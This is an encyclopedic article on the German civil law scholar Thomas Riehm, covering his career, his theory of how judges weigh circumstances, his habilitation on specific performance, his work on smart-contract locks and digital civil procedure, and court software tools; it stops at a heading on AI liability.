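# Thomas Riehm: German civil law scholar at the University of Passau

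## Who is Thomas Riehm, and how did Riehm become a professor in Passau?

Thomas Riehm, born in 1973, is a German legal scholar who holds the Chair of German and European Private Law, Civil Procedure and Legal Theory at the University of Passau, in Lower Bavaria. Private law covers dealings among people and companies, from sales contracts to road accidents, and its main German statute is the Civil Code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch, or BGB). Civil procedure governs how courts hear such disputes. Legal theory includes the question of how a judge gets from the general words of a statute to a decision about one case, which was the subject of Riehm's doctoral book.

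The project database of the German Research Foundation (DFG) lists the chair as *Lehrstuhl für Deutsches und Europäisches Privatrecht, Zivilverfahrensrecht und Rechtstheorie* (Chair of German and European Private Law, Civil Procedure and Legal Theory). The name doesn't mention digital law, but the chair works in that field. When Universität Passau advertised a research post there in 2024, it listed IT security law and the digitalisation of civil proceedings among the research areas, alongside general contract and liability law. The lectures still cover traditional subjects such as civil procedure. *Hilfsmittelbekanntmachung zur Klausur am 21.07.2025* (2025) is Riehm's list of permitted books for a July 2025 exam in the course Civil Procedure II.

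### The path to a chair

German lawyers take two state examinations, the first after university and the second after about two years of practical training in courts and law offices. Michael Beurskens, a colleague of Riehm's, passed the first in February 2000 and the second in September 2003, according to the University of Passau's *Prof. Dr. Michael Beurskens*. Aspiring professors normally add a doctorate and then a Habilitation, a second and larger piece of research. They then apply for chairs, and often stand in temporarily at a university with a vacant one. This stage can take years. FAU's *Lebenslauf* describes a law professor who held fixed-term posts in Munich from 2008, began standing in at other universities in 2014 and became a full professor in Kiel in June 2018.

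According to the publisher's author note for *Der Grundsatz der Naturalerfüllung* (2015), Riehm studied law in Munich, completed a doctorate in 2006, and then worked in Paris as a subject lecturer for the German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD). Riehm completed the Habilitation in 2011 on specific performance, the creditor's right to the very thing owed instead of money. The DFG lists a completed research fellowship on the same subject with Riehm as applicant. After standing in as a professor at Augsburg, Riehm took a first chair at Marburg in 2012, for civil law, comparative law, European private law and civil procedure, and moved in 2013 to a chair at Passau whose title also included legal theory.

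Outside the university, Riehm has a reputation in arbitration, where private arbitrators decide disputes instead of a state court. Best Lawyers, a ranking that relies on surveys of other lawyers, has listed Riehm since 2022 for arbitration and mediation and for international arbitration. The profile, *Thomas Riehm*, suggests standing among colleagues but little else, since it names no case or office and gives the university as Riehm's firm. The interest in arbitration matches Riehm's teaching, as Riehm also signs the examination notice for Passau's specialisation in civil dispute resolution, *Schwerpunktbereich 3*.

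### The doctoral book: how judges weigh

Riehm's book *Abwägungsentscheidungen in der praktischen Rechtsanwendung* (Munich, 2006), roughly "Weighing Decisions in the Practical Application of Law", examines how German courts weigh the circumstances of a case. Riehm restated its theory while at Marburg in a 2013 article, *Die „Würdigung aller Umstände des Einzelfalls“*, whose footnotes cite the book by page. The article observes that countless judgments leave a question to the trial judge "considering all the circumstances of the individual case". A search of the legal database juris in December 2012 gave more than 22,000 hits for three variants of the phrase, but hardly anyone had studied what judges do when they follow it.

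Courts weigh the reasons for and against a conclusion and decide which side prevails. A typical case is section 275(2) BGB, under which a seller may refuse to deliver an item if the effort would be grossly out of proportion to the buyer's interest in having it. The statute gives no figure at which disproportion becomes gross, so the court has to judge.

This is hard to reconcile with the textbook picture of legal reasoning, the judicial syllogism, in which a judge takes a rule (a seller who cannot possibly deliver need not deliver), adds a fact (the painting burned) and draws the conclusion, with no apparent weighing. Some critics go further and contrast strict rule-following with "free" weighing. The constitutional lawyer Walter Leisner called the use of weighing everywhere a danger to the rule of law.

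Riehm denies the opposition. Judges already weigh considerations when they interpret a statute, because its wording, history and purpose can conflict, and when they assess witnesses and documents. Considering all the circumstances of a case is a third activity. It produces no general rule, because its result holds for one case only. It also does not establish a fact, because no expert can measure whether circumstances "justify" immediate withdrawal from a contract. The answer can be right, defensible or wrong, but never empirically true. This activity therefore belongs to the step between rule and conclusion, where the judge decides whether established facts fall under a legal term. That step is too trivial to notice in the case of a burnt painting, but it takes a value judgement when the term is a word such as "reasonable" or "appropriate".

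A rival school, associated with Wolfgang Fikentscher, avoids this result by refining the rule until it fits only the case at hand, which leaves nothing to weigh. Riehm objects that such a rule can be used only once, so people cannot plan by it, scholars cannot usefully argue about it, and later courts get no guidance from it. German procedure supports this objection, because a court admits an appeal for the sake of uniform case law only where two courts differ over an abstract proposition of law. Some open terms do become rules that need no weighing. For example, the courts of appeal have turned "appropriate" child maintenance into the Düsseldorf Table, where a judge can look up the sum in standard cases. Most open terms do not become such rules, and for them Riehm breaks the weighing into steps.

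### The steps, with an illustration

In an invented example, not one of Riehm's, a magazine prints a photograph of a government minister leaving a cancer clinic, and the minister asks a civil court to forbid further publication. The court has to weigh the minister's privacy against press freedom. Both are fundamental rights, and courts weigh such rights in private law as they do in constitutional law.

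The court first selects the relevant factors. In the minister's case, these might include the private nature of illness, the minister's office, the public's interest in knowing whether the minister can do the job, and how the photographer got the picture. The court's choice is limited. Riehm explains that under section 275(2), a court must consider the debtor's effort, the creditor's interest and the debtor's responsibility for the obstacle, but must ignore the contract price and the debtor's sex or religion. Similarly, the judge in the minister's case would have to ignore the minister's party and any distaste for the magazine.

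The court next considers weight, which is of two types. A consideration has abstract weight because of the kind of consideration it is. For example, the court might hold that facts about health deserve more protection than facts about shopping, and that a report on fitness for office deserves more than gossip. Courts rarely use numbers here, but judging one consideration "more important than" another is enough to give the weighing some structure. These judgments apply beyond the single case, so scholars can dispute them and a higher court can set them down for future cases.

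Concrete weight is the degree to which a consideration is present in the case at hand. It depends, for example, on whether the minister was at the clinic for a routine check or was about to miss months of work, and whether the minister had spoken about the illness in public. A judge can take evidence on these facts, but there is no outside standard for how much they count. Riehm accepts that the judge has to decide this by personal conviction, much as when deciding whether to believe a witness.

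The court then compares the two sides. Sometimes this comparison is enough to settle the result. When an injured person helped to cause the harm, for example, the court divides the loss under section 254 BGB, using percentages based on its view of each side's share. The minister, however, needs a yes or a no, which requires a threshold. Riehm calls this threshold the *Wertungsmaß*, on the model of the standard of proof. Usually the better reasons are enough to meet it, but a word like "gross" in the statute raises the threshold.

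Riehm proposes a *Wertungslast*, or burden of evaluation, for cases where a court remains undecided. This is the most contested part of the theory. It works like the burden of proof but applies to doubt about a value judgement, even when the facts are clear. The party who relies on a legal term loses if the court is not convinced that the term applies. If the minister has to establish that privacy outweighs the public interest, an undecided court dismisses the claim. The wording of a statute can shift the burden. A buyer may withdraw from a contract over defective goods unless the breach is "insignificant", and because of that negative wording, the seller loses if the court cannot decide whether it is.

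Most German authors hold that a judge has to keep working on a question of law until he or she reaches an answer. Riehm replies that nobody can force a conviction, and that every practising lawyer knows what it is like to lean one way today and the other way tomorrow. This argument is only moderately strong, since an opponent can tell the judge to think again. The statutes give him better support. Section 305c(2) BGB resolves doubts about the meaning of standard terms against the business that uses them, and the courts apply it only to doubts that remain after every method of interpretation has been tried. If such doubts can remain there, it is hard to see why they could not remain elsewhere. Riehm still keeps the burden as a last resort, and expects it to matter mainly where the statute sets a raised threshold.

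### What a higher court can check

The steps are meant to make a judge's weighing open to review. A higher court can examine only the written reasons, because it cannot observe the judge's thinking and there is no objective measure of concrete weight by which to verify the outcome. Some of Riehm's tests apply to any legal decision. The reasons must be consistent and relevant, and the judge must actually have weighed the considerations. Other tests come from interpreting the particular statute, and concern the permitted considerations, their abstract weight, the threshold and the burden. Lawyers can disagree about this second group, but once a supreme court has settled a point, a judgment that departs from it contains an identifiable error. As examples of such review, Riehm cites decisions from 2011 and 2012 in which the Federal Court of Justice found a lower court's assessment of contributory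 fault incomplete and its calculation of compensation for non-material harm inadequate.

In the minister's case, a higher court could object that the trial judge overlooked the minister's own public statements about the illness, or treated gossip as equal to political reporting. But it could not show that the judge gave too little weight to the three-month absence. It could only weigh the factors again, and Riehm describes the result as a second decision with no better claim to objective correctness than the first. If the second decision prevails, it is because the law gives the higher court the last word.

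How much this achieves depends on what decides the case. If a court forgets a consideration or misplaces a burden, the losing party can point to the error. But many hard cases depend on how much weight each consideration deserves in the circumstances, and two courts may reach opposite results that are both defensible. A judge with hidden motives can also write faultless reasons, and Riehm concedes that review fails there unless the pretence comes to light. Some critics call weighing irrational because it has no single correct result. Riehm replies that their standard would condemn nearly all application of law, since nearly all of it involves value judgements. That seems right, but it also means that the theory defends a procedure without guaranteeing outcomes.

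### Tort, damages and the basic terms of liability

Besides theory, Riehm has written on ordinary private law, often with Hans Christoph Grigoleit, a professor at Ludwig Maximilian University (LMU) in Munich. Their textbook on tort and damages, *Schuldrecht IV – Deliktsrecht und Schadensrecht*, came out in 2011 in a series for students preparing for civil law examinations. The publication list in LMU München's *Prof. Dr. jur. Hans Christoph Grigoleit* gives further editions in 2017 and 2022. The collaboration goes back to 2002 and includes *Die Kategorien des Schadensersatzes im Leistungsstörungsrecht*, a 2003 journal article on the kinds of damages a creditor can claim when performance goes wrong. Riehm was thus publishing on contract law well before the doctorate. In 2017 both were among the eleven editors of a volume for the eightieth birthday of Claus-Wilhelm Canaris, whose writings on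 legal method Riehm's 2013 article cites throughout. Former pupils and close colleagues usually edit such volumes, so the editorship places Riehm in that circle, but it doesn't show who supervised the doctorate.

The textbook's subject depends on the distinction between contract and tort. A contract creates duties between people who have agreed to them, and a party who breaks such a duty may owe the other damages. Tort law decides when someone must pay for harm done to another person, even a stranger with whom they have no agreement. The basic rule in both areas is fault-based liability, which means that a person pays only for harm caused intentionally or carelessly. The main tort provision, section 823(1) BGB, covers injury to life, body, health, freedom, property and similar rights, and the injured person generally has to prove fault. In contract, a party in breach owes damages under section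 280(1) unless it can show that it was not responsible.

Carelessness is one of the open terms from the doctoral book, because a court has to judge how much care the situation required. Under strict liability, the court does not have to judge this, because a person who creates or controls a particular risk must pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. For instance, the registered keeper of a car generally owes damages when its operation injures a pedestrian, even if the driver made no mistake. German law treats strict liability as the exception and places most of it in special statutes outside the BGB, each covering a specific source of danger such as motor vehicles or defective products.

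## What did Riehm's habilitation say about specific performance?

Riehm's habilitation, *Der Grundsatz der Naturalerfüllung* ("The Principle of Specific Performance", 2015), is about when creditors may insist on the very thing they are owed and when they must accept damages instead. A creditor here is anyone to whom another person owes something, so the buyer of a van is a creditor until the seller hands it over.

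Over 608 pages, Riehm studies the principle and its limits through history, comparative law, economics and legal doctrine, meaning the systematic reading of the statute. He develops one model for both contractual and statutory claims. A buyer's claim to delivery is contractual, while a statutory claim needs no agreement, as when an owner demands a stolen bicycle back. The research fellowship on the same subject had a slightly different plan. Its full title, as the DFG lists it, describes an economic, philosophical and comparative study of why the law privileges "primary" claims over a creditor's "secondary" rights, together with an analysis of the provisions that lead from one to the other. The publisher's summary includes history but not philosophy. Claus-Wilhelm Canaris, the scholar of legal method whose birthday volume Riehm later helped to edit, hosted the fellowship, according to the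 DFG's *Professor Dr. Claus-Wilhelm Canaris*.

All of this involves the distinction between primary and secondary claims. A primary claim is for the performance itself, while secondary claims, such as damages, arise when something goes wrong with the performance. Li (2023), in *Das System des Leistungsstörungsrechts*, a Passau thesis comparing German and Chinese contract law, cites the habilitation by page on most of the provisions involved. Riehm supervised the thesis, so Li is well informed but not independent.

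### From the thing owed to money

Section 241(1) BGB entitles the creditor to demand performance from the debtor. On Riehm's reading, as Li reports it, a buyer has this claim because of the contract alone and can enforce it as soon as delivery is due, even if the seller has not broken any duty. A rival view treats the claim as a remedy for breach. The difference affects who has to prove what. If the claim depended on a breach, a buyer suing for a van would have to prove that the seller had not delivered it. Section 363 BGB places that burden on the creditor only after he or she has accepted something as performance, so the remedy view fits the statute badly. This is a good argument about what the BGB contains, but it can't show that the BGB's approach is better. Winkelmann, writing in 2021, disagrees with Riehm's reading and holds that the claim requires non-performance as well as a due date.

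Riehm applies the same thinking to defective goods. A buyer who receives a van with a faulty gearbox can demand "cure", which means repair or replacement. Riehm sees cure as what remains of the original claim, since the seller owed a van without defects from the start. That explains why the buyer need not show that the seller was careless. *Das System der Ansprüche* (Avenarius 2017), a teaching sheet from Bonn, instead lists cure among the secondary claims, next to withdrawal and damages.

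It also raises the question of what happens when a buyer has the gearbox repaired without first giving the seller a chance to do it. The Federal Court of Justice denies the buyer any remedy, even recovery of the money the seller saved by not doing the repair. Li lists Riehm among the critics of this rule. The rule takes the priority of performance a long way, because it leaves the seller of a defective van better off than if he had been asked to repair it.

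Section 275 BGB limits the primary claim, and its first three subsections work differently. Under subsection (1), the claim is excluded automatically if performance is impossible. If the van has burned, for example, there is nothing to weigh. A seller who has sold the van to somebody else cannot rely on this subsection, because the new owner might sell it back. Performance becomes impossible only once it is certain that the seller cannot recover the van, and the seller must prove that. Riehm adds that, since the reform of the law of obligations in 2002, a court must settle whether performance is possible before it orders the debtor to perform, even if the debtor is to blame for the obstacle. The legal historian Martin Schermaier is sceptical about this.

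Subsection (2) covers performance that is possible but senseless. Suppose a ring worth €5,000 to its buyer falls into a lake and recovering it would cost €200,000. The seller may refuse to recover it but has to invoke that right, and can still choose to send divers. In the weighing described earlier, the habilitation measures the buyer's interest in the ring by the damages he or she could claim in its place, so the seller has to go to more trouble when the buyer would lose more.

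A seller who caused the obstacle must make a greater effort, but even deliberate conduct does not rule out the defence. Some scholars, including Eduard Picker and Thomas Lobinger, see a conflict with freedom of contract because a court relieves a party of a promise on grounds of cost. Li places Riehm in the opposing camp with Canaris and Grigoleit. But in their 2002 textbook on the reform, Riehm and Stephan Lorenz argue that the subsection must be read strictly so that it does not undermine the principle that people must keep their contracts.

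Rising costs alone therefore rarely excuse a supplier from performing. If the market price of steel triples, the supplier's costs rise, but so does the value of the steel to the customer, so there is no gross disproportion between the two. The supplier can rely only on section 313 BGB, which allows a court to adjust a contract whose basis has collapsed. The pandemic tested this boundary. In *Das Leistungsstörungsrecht und seine Grenzen in Zeiten von Covid-19*, Riehm and Thomas (2020) used contracts for work as their example. They argued that where the parties had neither foreseen nor allocated the risk, the statutory rules on disrupted performance determine who bears the loss, subject to correction under section 313.

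Subsection (3) protects people who must perform in person, such as a singer whose child is dangerously ill. Here the debtor's own interests count, but according to Li, Riehm includes only non-material ones, such as conscience or family. Wolfgang Ernst, who wrote the section on this provision in a leading commentary, disagrees. If the court remains undecided, the singer loses. Li cites the burden of evaluation from Riehm's doctoral book here.

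### When the creditor may ask for damages

If the primary claim survives, the creditor cannot simply demand money instead. For damages *in place of* performance, section 280(3) BGB adds conditions to those in section 280(1), depending on the type of breach.

- **Performance is late or defective but still possible (section 281).** The creditor must normally set a reasonable deadline and wait for it to pass. Once the creditor then demands damages in place of performance, the claim to the thing itself ends.
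- **The debtor has violated the creditor's other interests (section 282).** A decorator who paints well but keeps breaking the furniture is the usual sort of case. The creditor can claim damages if accepting further work would be unreasonable.
- **Section 275 has released the debtor (section 283).** A deadline would be pointless, so the creditor can claim damages at once.

Riehm calls the deadline a peculiarity of German law. It gives the seller a second chance to earn the price and stops the buyer from using a small delay to escape the contract. If the van has fallen in value from €10,000 to €7,000 since the sale, the buyer might welcome a one-day delay. The deadline still holds the buyer to the contract, so the priority of performance protects debtors as well as creditors.

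A similar order applies when somebody owes compensation from the outset, for example after a road accident. Section 249(1) BGB makes restoration in kind the starting point, requiring the person liable to restore the situation that would exist without the harmful event. Section 249(2) lets the victim of an injury or of damage to property claim the cost of restoration in money instead. In other cases, section 250 allows the victim to set a deadline for restoration and claim money afterwards. Section 251 replaces restoration with money where restoration is impossible or insufficient, and lets the person liable pay money where it would be disproportionately expensive.

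The parallel makes a single model attractive. In both areas the creditor starts with a right to performance or restoration in kind and moves to money if that becomes impossible or too costly, or after a deadline. But the drafters of the 2002 reform, who modelled section 275(2) partly on section 251(2), as Li notes, set a higher threshold by requiring *gross* disproportion. Applying both systems also causes a problem when a creditor claims damages for non-performance. If restoration in kind applied there too, the creditor would recover through damages the same performance that section 275 or section 281 had just excluded. Gebauer's 2002 dissertation, *Naturalrestitution beim Schadensersatz wegen Nichterfüllung*, is devoted to that problem.

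### The common law, and the case for letting sellers break contracts

English courts, by contrast, normally award damages and order specific performance only if damages would be inadequate. According to Lobach's comparison of German, Dutch and English law, *Inhalt und Grenzen des Erfüllungsanspruchs* (2022), they consider whether the creditor can get the same thing elsewhere, whether it is unique, how hard the loss is to calculate, and whether the court would have to supervise the work. Courts treat land as unique, but not an ordinary van.

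Many comparative lawyers think this contrast is smaller in practice than in theory. Ernst Rabel, who called the claim to performance the backbone of the obligation, said this of sales law in 1936, and the English scholar Guenter Treitel agreed. The House of Lords took the same view in 1997 in *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll*, but the judge who gave the reasons conceded, "I have made no investigations of civilian systems". Lobach points out that authors often repeat this view without giving reasons, and sets out to test it. The view is at least plausible, because a buyer who can get an identical van next door will rarely spend months suing for the first one.

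Economics is one of Riehm's four approaches, and the best-known economic argument in this field is against specific performance. According to the theory of efficient breach, the law should let a seller break a contract and pay damages if somebody else values the goods more. In an invented example, a seller has agreed to sell a van for €10,000 to a buyer who values it at €12,000 and has not yet paid. Before delivery, a third party offers €15,000, exactly what the van is worth to that person.

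If damages are the only remedy, the seller accepts the higher offer and pays the buyer €2,000 for the lost profit. The seller keeps €13,000 instead of €10,000, the buyer is no worse off, and the van goes to the person who values it most. If the buyer can insist on delivery, several outcomes are possible.

| What happens | Who ends up with the van | Seller has | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller breaks the contract and pays damages | Third party | €13,000 | €2,000 |
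| Buyer insists on delivery and keeps the van | Buyer | €10,000 | €2,000 |
| Buyer insists on delivery and resells | Third party | €10,000 | €5,000 |
| Seller pays the buyer €3,500 for a release | Third party | €11,500 | €3,500 |

The third party can get the van under either remedy. The remedy determines who keeps the extra €3,000, and it is not obvious why the person who broke the contract should keep it. Defenders of efficient breach reply that resale and negotiation cost money. If the buyer never hears of the third party, or the two sides quarrel over the price of a release, the van may stay with the buyer, in which case the €3,000 is lost.

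Damages can also be inefficient, because a court has to estimate what the van was worth to the buyer. Suppose it was worth €16,000, perhaps because the buyer had already fitted out a workshop around it, but the buyer can prove only €12,000. The seller breaks the contract and gains €3,000, while the buyer receives €2,000 for a loss of €6,000, and the van goes to someone who values it less. Specific performance avoids this mistake, since the buyer would refuse any offer below the van's true value to them. Which remedy is more efficient therefore depends on whether bargaining or valuation goes wrong more often, which cannot be determined from the theory alone.

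German law also removes much of the seller's incentive to breach. If the seller has already transferred the van and cannot get it back, the buyer may claim what the seller received for it under section 285 BGB, and the courts extend this to the price of a resale. The buyer pays the agreed €10,000 and collects €15,000, so the seller gains nothing from the breach.

### Fidelity to contract, or something wider?

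A more traditional defence of specific performance appeals to fidelity: someone who promised a van should deliver it, because paying money is not the same as keeping one's word. Marc-Philippe Weller devoted a book to this idea, *Die Vertragstreue* (2009), although he also argues from the interests of the parties and from economics. Li cites Weller for the view that performance in kind is the purpose of a contract.

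Fidelity has two weaknesses as a general justification. English lawyers also believe that contracts bind, yet they usually award damages, so the maxim that people must keep their agreements cannot by itself decide between the remedies. Lobach finds the maxim rather uninformative. Fidelity also cannot justify claims where nobody made a promise, such as a claim against a thief to return a bicycle or against a careless driver to restore a damaged car. Since Riehm covers statutory claims as well, his model needs a justification that does not depend on a promise. The natural candidate is that the law has assigned a particular thing to a particular person, and that money is only a substitute for it. Fidelity might still explain why a seller has to meet the stricter test of gross disproportion and a wrongdoer does not, but only in part, because section 275 belongs to the general law of obligations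 and is not limited to contracts.

In ordinary contract cases the choice between the two justifications matters less. Li cites Riehm and Weller together on the claim that exists from the start and its consequences for the burden of proof. The publisher lists one review of Riehm's book, a sixteen-page piece by Stefan Arnold in the *Archiv für die civilistische Praxis* in 2020. Hannes Unberath had raised a more serious challenge to the whole subject in 2007, when he warned against overrating the practical importance of the priority of performance. In his view, it has real effect mainly where the creditor must set a deadline. Once that deadline has passed, a buyer can take the money and shop elsewhere, much as in England.

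## How did Riehm's work turn to digital law and digital courts?

A creditor whose debtor fails to perform normally has to sue, win and leave enforcement to a court bailiff. Software now lets a landlord or a bank lock a door or immobilise a car remotely when a payment doesn't arrive. In *Smart Contracts und verbotene Eigenmacht* (Riehm 2019), roughly "Smart Contracts and Unlawful Interference with Possession", a chapter in Fries and Paal's *Smart Contracts* (2019), Riehm examined whether German law allows such locks. An article in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* of 8 April 2018 about algorithms that take the law into their own hands prompted the chapter. He gives no broader reason for taking up digital subjects, but he had to change little to do so, since the chapter's central rule has been in the BGB since 1900.

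### Locks that enforce contracts

Riehm uses "smart contract" to mean any algorithm that carries out a contract automatically, whether it runs on a blockchain (a shared record kept on many computers) or on an ordinary database. The algorithm must take effect without any further act by either party, but it need not be clever.

Riehm argues that code has to obey the law, in response to enthusiasts for the technology who like to say that "code is law". Two parties may write their contract in a programming language if both understand it, as they may in any foreign language. But a business can't impose code on consumers as its standard terms, because they must have a reasonable chance to find out what the terms are. Even valid code is only the starting point for working out what the parties agreed. If both misread a line in the same way, their shared understanding counts. The program also keeps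 running when a court finds a clause invalid, or when one party rescinds the contract because the other deceived them, and it then enforces something that nobody owes.

This matters because the program also changes who has to go to court. Without it, the creditor has to sue and prove the claim, but once the lock has closed, the debtor has to sue and prove that it closed wrongly.

Sections 858 and following of the BGB forbid anyone to take or disturb another person's possession without that person's consent. Possession means actual control, so a tenant possesses a flat that belongs to the landlord. The possessor may resist by force, or obtain an interim court order without showing special urgency. In those proceedings, the other side cannot argue that it has a right to the thing. It has to bring that claim separately and wait for a bailiff to enforce it.

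Riehm holds that even if the customer agreed to the lock when signing the contract, only the possessor's actual will at the moment of the interference counts. Some textbook authors instead treat the possessor's consent as a legal transaction, which would make such a clause binding. Section 858 mentions a will but no declaration of it, and the neighbouring rules on gaining and losing possession also depend on actual will. These rules are meant to give quick, provisional protection, which a court could not provide if it first had to interpret an old contract and test its validity. The clause therefore creates only a presumption that the customer still agrees, and any sign of resistance rebuts it, even after the event. The customer may be breaking the contract by resisting, but the creditor still acts unlawfully. The Reichsgericht, Germany's highest civil court until 1945, had already ruled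 in a similar case that a seller could not take back a lorry against the buyer's current will, even though the seller had reserved the right to do so if the buyer fell more than 15 days behind with an instalment.

Riehm tests the rule on three cases. In one, a tenant falls two months behind with the rent, the landlord's software sends a notice of termination, and a month later the electronic lock stops accepting the tenant's key. The landlord has taken possession away from the tenant completely, just as if someone had changed the lock by hand. The tenant may break the door open at once without owing damages, and if the tenant calls a locksmith instead, the landlord has to pay. This holds even if the landlord has validly ended the lease and is entitled to the flat.

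The result is different when a gas supplier automatically cuts off a customer who owes more than €500, even if it is December and the flat goes cold. The Federal Court of Justice has held that even a landlord who stops the heating supply does not interfere with possession of the flat. Riehm thinks this must apply all the more to the supplier, since possessing a flat does not give anyone a right to future deliveries from a third party. The supply regulations apply instead, and they allow a cut-off two weeks after a warning, a period that a program can easily count. But the supplier loses the right to cut off the gas if the customer shows that the consequences would be out of proportion to the breach and that payment is likely. Riehm says this exception is hard to turn into an algorithm because it requires weighing all the circumstances of each case, a process he had analysed in his doctoral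 book. In practice the customer has to object, and the supplier has to consider the objection outside the automated routine.

With a remote cut-off, the supplier also does not have to enter the customer's home, which might have required a court order. Riehm thinks the customer loses no legal protection, because the order protects only the privacy of the home and nobody enters it. He is right about the purpose of the rule, but a judge used to consider the case of a customer who refused entry before the gas was cut off, and now the customer has to go to court afterwards.

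The car is the most disputed case. A buyer has financed it with a €30,000 loan and transferred ownership to the bank as security. After three missed instalments, repeated ignored warnings and ten "grace starts", the engine no longer starts, and the buyer cannot drive an asthmatic daughter to hospital. Paulus and Matzke compare this to the heating case and see no interference as long as the buyer can still get into the car. Riehm replies that the heating customer does not yet have the gas, whereas the ability to drive is part of possessing a car and requires nothing more from the owner. He concludes that the bank disturbs the buyer's possession, and that the people who chose to use the device may even be guilty of criminal coercion.

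This is convincing for a car that needs nothing from the bank once the buyer has the keys. It is less convincing where driving depends on a continuing service, and Riehm accepts that mobility packages that include electricity, for example, may need different treatment. Robin Matzke, who also wrote for the volume, puts more emphasis on the opportunities of digital enforcement. He points out that software makers have built expiry dates into programs since the 1980s. The Federal Court of Justice accepted this in principle, provided that the maker neither hid the lock nor used it to apply pressure. Those cases concerned the use of software, not control of a flat or a car, so they don't refute Riehm's argument. Riehm still sees wide scope for smart contracts in payments and transfers of digital tokens, where courts need only check that the standard terms are fair.

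### Data, lectures and an institute

Personal data raises a related problem about consent. Riehm's paper on the free revocability of consent and the structure of the obligation appeared in the same volume as Hoeren's *Dateneigentum und Datenbesitz* (2020). Many online services ask users for data instead of money, and European data protection law lets users withdraw consent at any time. A person who promises money cannot withdraw so freely, so it is unclear in what sense the user owes anything. Riehm's answer for the locked car was that withdrawing consent is effective even where it breaks the contract. That answer is harder to apply to data, because a user who had to pay damages for withdrawing would hardly be free to withdraw.

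Riehm also brought practitioners to Passau. With Martin Fries, one of the editors of the smart contracts volume, he ran a free public lecture series, Universität Passau's *Legal Tech* (2018), from October 2018 to February 2019. The nine speakers, none of them a judge, came mainly from law firms, companies and start-ups, including the claims business myRight and the software firm BRYTER. Markus Kaulartz, a lawyer in Munich, spoke on resolving disputes over smart contracts.

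Digital courts became prominent in Riehm's work in 2021. That March, Passau's Institute for the Law of the Digital Society (IRDG), which studies digitalisation across the different branches of law, held a workshop on a discussion paper about modernising civil procedure. A working group set up by the presidents of Germany's higher civil courts had just published the paper. Riehm was the institute's acting spokesperson at the time, according to the invitation, Universität Passau's *Fachöffentlicher Workshop Digitalisierung und Zivilverfahren* (2021), and was its spokesperson by 2025. His stated reason for the workshop was that the paper took only the perspective of the state courts, while arbitration tribunals and consumer dispute bodies faced many of the same problems and had experience to share. This fits his existing work on arbitration, but it explains only the workshop, not his wider turn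 to digital law.

The institute also produced a book of legislation for people working in the field, *Digitalrecht – Textsammlung mit Einführungen* ("Digital Law: Collected Texts with Introductions", 2023). Riehm edited it with five colleagues, including Michael Beurskens and Moritz Hennemann. Hennemann's *Publikationsverzeichnis* (2025) lists it at 1,444 pages.

### The handbook on digital civil proceedings

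Riehm's largest project on digital courts is the handbook *Digitalisierung und Zivilverfahren* ("Digitalisation and Civil Proceedings", 2023), which he edited with Sina Dörr, a judge at the Cologne Regional Court. They developed it alongside a second lecture series, Universität Passau's *Ringvorlesung Legal Tech WS 2022/23* (2022), which they opened with a talk on digitalisation and access to law. Every speaker in the series also wrote for the handbook. Seven of the speakers were judges, a marked change from the programme four years earlier.

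The book has 33 chapters. After an introductory part, it covers lawyers, courts, alternatives to court and finally the future of civil procedure. The chapters on lawyers discuss finding clients online, bundling claims and estimating the risk of a lawsuit. Those on courts discuss chatbots, electronic files, video hearings and digital evidence. Mediation, consumer dispute resolution and arbitration have their own part, in keeping with Riehm's complaint about the 2021 discussion paper.

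The problem of access to law connects these subjects. A right is of little use to people who do not know they have it, or for whom enforcing it takes too much time and money. In the opening chapter, Riehm and Dörr call the digitalisation of civil procedure a question of survival for the *Rechtsstaat*, the state under the rule of law. They present digitalisation as a way to make access easier, and then discuss what it demands of lawyers and the justice system. If people give up on the courts altogether, a state can hardly claim to protect their rights, so the strong word "survival" makes more sense, even for a subject that includes form design and file formats.

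Whether that is happening is an empirical question. In the next chapter, Cord Brügmann discusses research into unmet legal needs, meaning legal problems for which people get no adequate help, and addresses the objection that Germany has hardly any barriers to access. German courts have offices where people without a lawyer can have a claim or application written down. As a practical remedy, Dörr's own chapter proposes offering this service online through a justice portal.

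### Tools on trial in the courts

By the winter of 2024/25, the lectures had moved on to software that courts were already developing or using. The institute called the series "Reallabor Zivilprozess", or civil procedure as a real-world laboratory (Universität Passau, *Ringvorlesung Legal Tech WS 2024/25*, 2024). The eight sessions covered topics including an online tool for filing claims, the automatic anonymisation of judgments, and the systems MAKI, FraUKe, Codefy and OLGA from courts in different parts of the country.

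Several of these tools respond to mass litigation, in which thousands of people bring nearly identical claims. For example, if 2,000 passengers sue an airline over the same cancelled flight, the legal question is the same in every case, but the judge still has to find out who held a valid booking and who has already received a refund. In 2023, Lower Saxony, the home of MAKI, was testing an AI assistant for such cases, and a research team was studying the test, according to Universität Göttingen's *Künstliche Intelligenz unterstützt Richterinnen und Richter in Zivilprozessen* (2023). OLGA, from Stuttgart, also assists judges before they reach a decision, according to Oberlandesgericht Celle's *Stellungnahme 18/158*, the court's submission to the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia.

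Tianyu Yuan, who presented Codefy in the series, wrote the handbook's chapter on document analysis. Document analysis software filters a file for relevant passages, sorts them by topic and updates the result as new documents arrive. Yuan also discusses the legal limits, including judicial independence and the parties' right to a hearing.

Riehm's remark about the gas supply does not settle how far such tools could go, because he was writing about conditions that a programmer fixes in advance. Current language models can process a customer's account of illness or hardship without anyone having coded for it. The doctoral book gives a more lasting reason for caution. Software could well check a draft judgment for the errors that a higher court can identify, and it could suggest how much weight a circumstance should carry. But if the decision about weight rests on the judge's personal conviction,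 as Riehm holds, the judge cannot simply adopt the suggestion. This follows from the theory of weighing, but Riehm has not said it about MAKI or OLGA.

### The Berlin lecture

On 12 February 2025 Riehm gave a talk titled "Civil Procedure of the Future – Future of Civil Procedure" to the Juristische Gesellschaft zu Berlin, a lawyers' society, at the city's court of appeal. According to the announcement, Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Juristische Gesellschaft zu Berlin* (2025), the number of new civil cases had fallen almost steadily for more than 20 years, yet the courts complained of overload and proceedings were taking longer. Mass claims partly explain this, since they can overwhelm particular courts while the national total declines. Reformers will find it hard to address both trends at once. Faster processing would relieve the judges but do little for people who never file a claim,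 and an easier way to file would bring the courts more work.

Riehm was to present and critically examine proposals that several working groups had put forward in 2024. He had co-chaired a working group on the civil procedure of the future for the presidents of the higher civil courts, and belonged to the "Berliner Gruppe", an interdisciplinary think tank. He also co-chaired a group on technology in arbitration at the German Arbitration Institute. Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin credits him with many years of academic and practical work on modernising procedure, and announced a second edition of the handbook for 2025.

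## What does Riehm say about liability for AI, and why reject the e-person?

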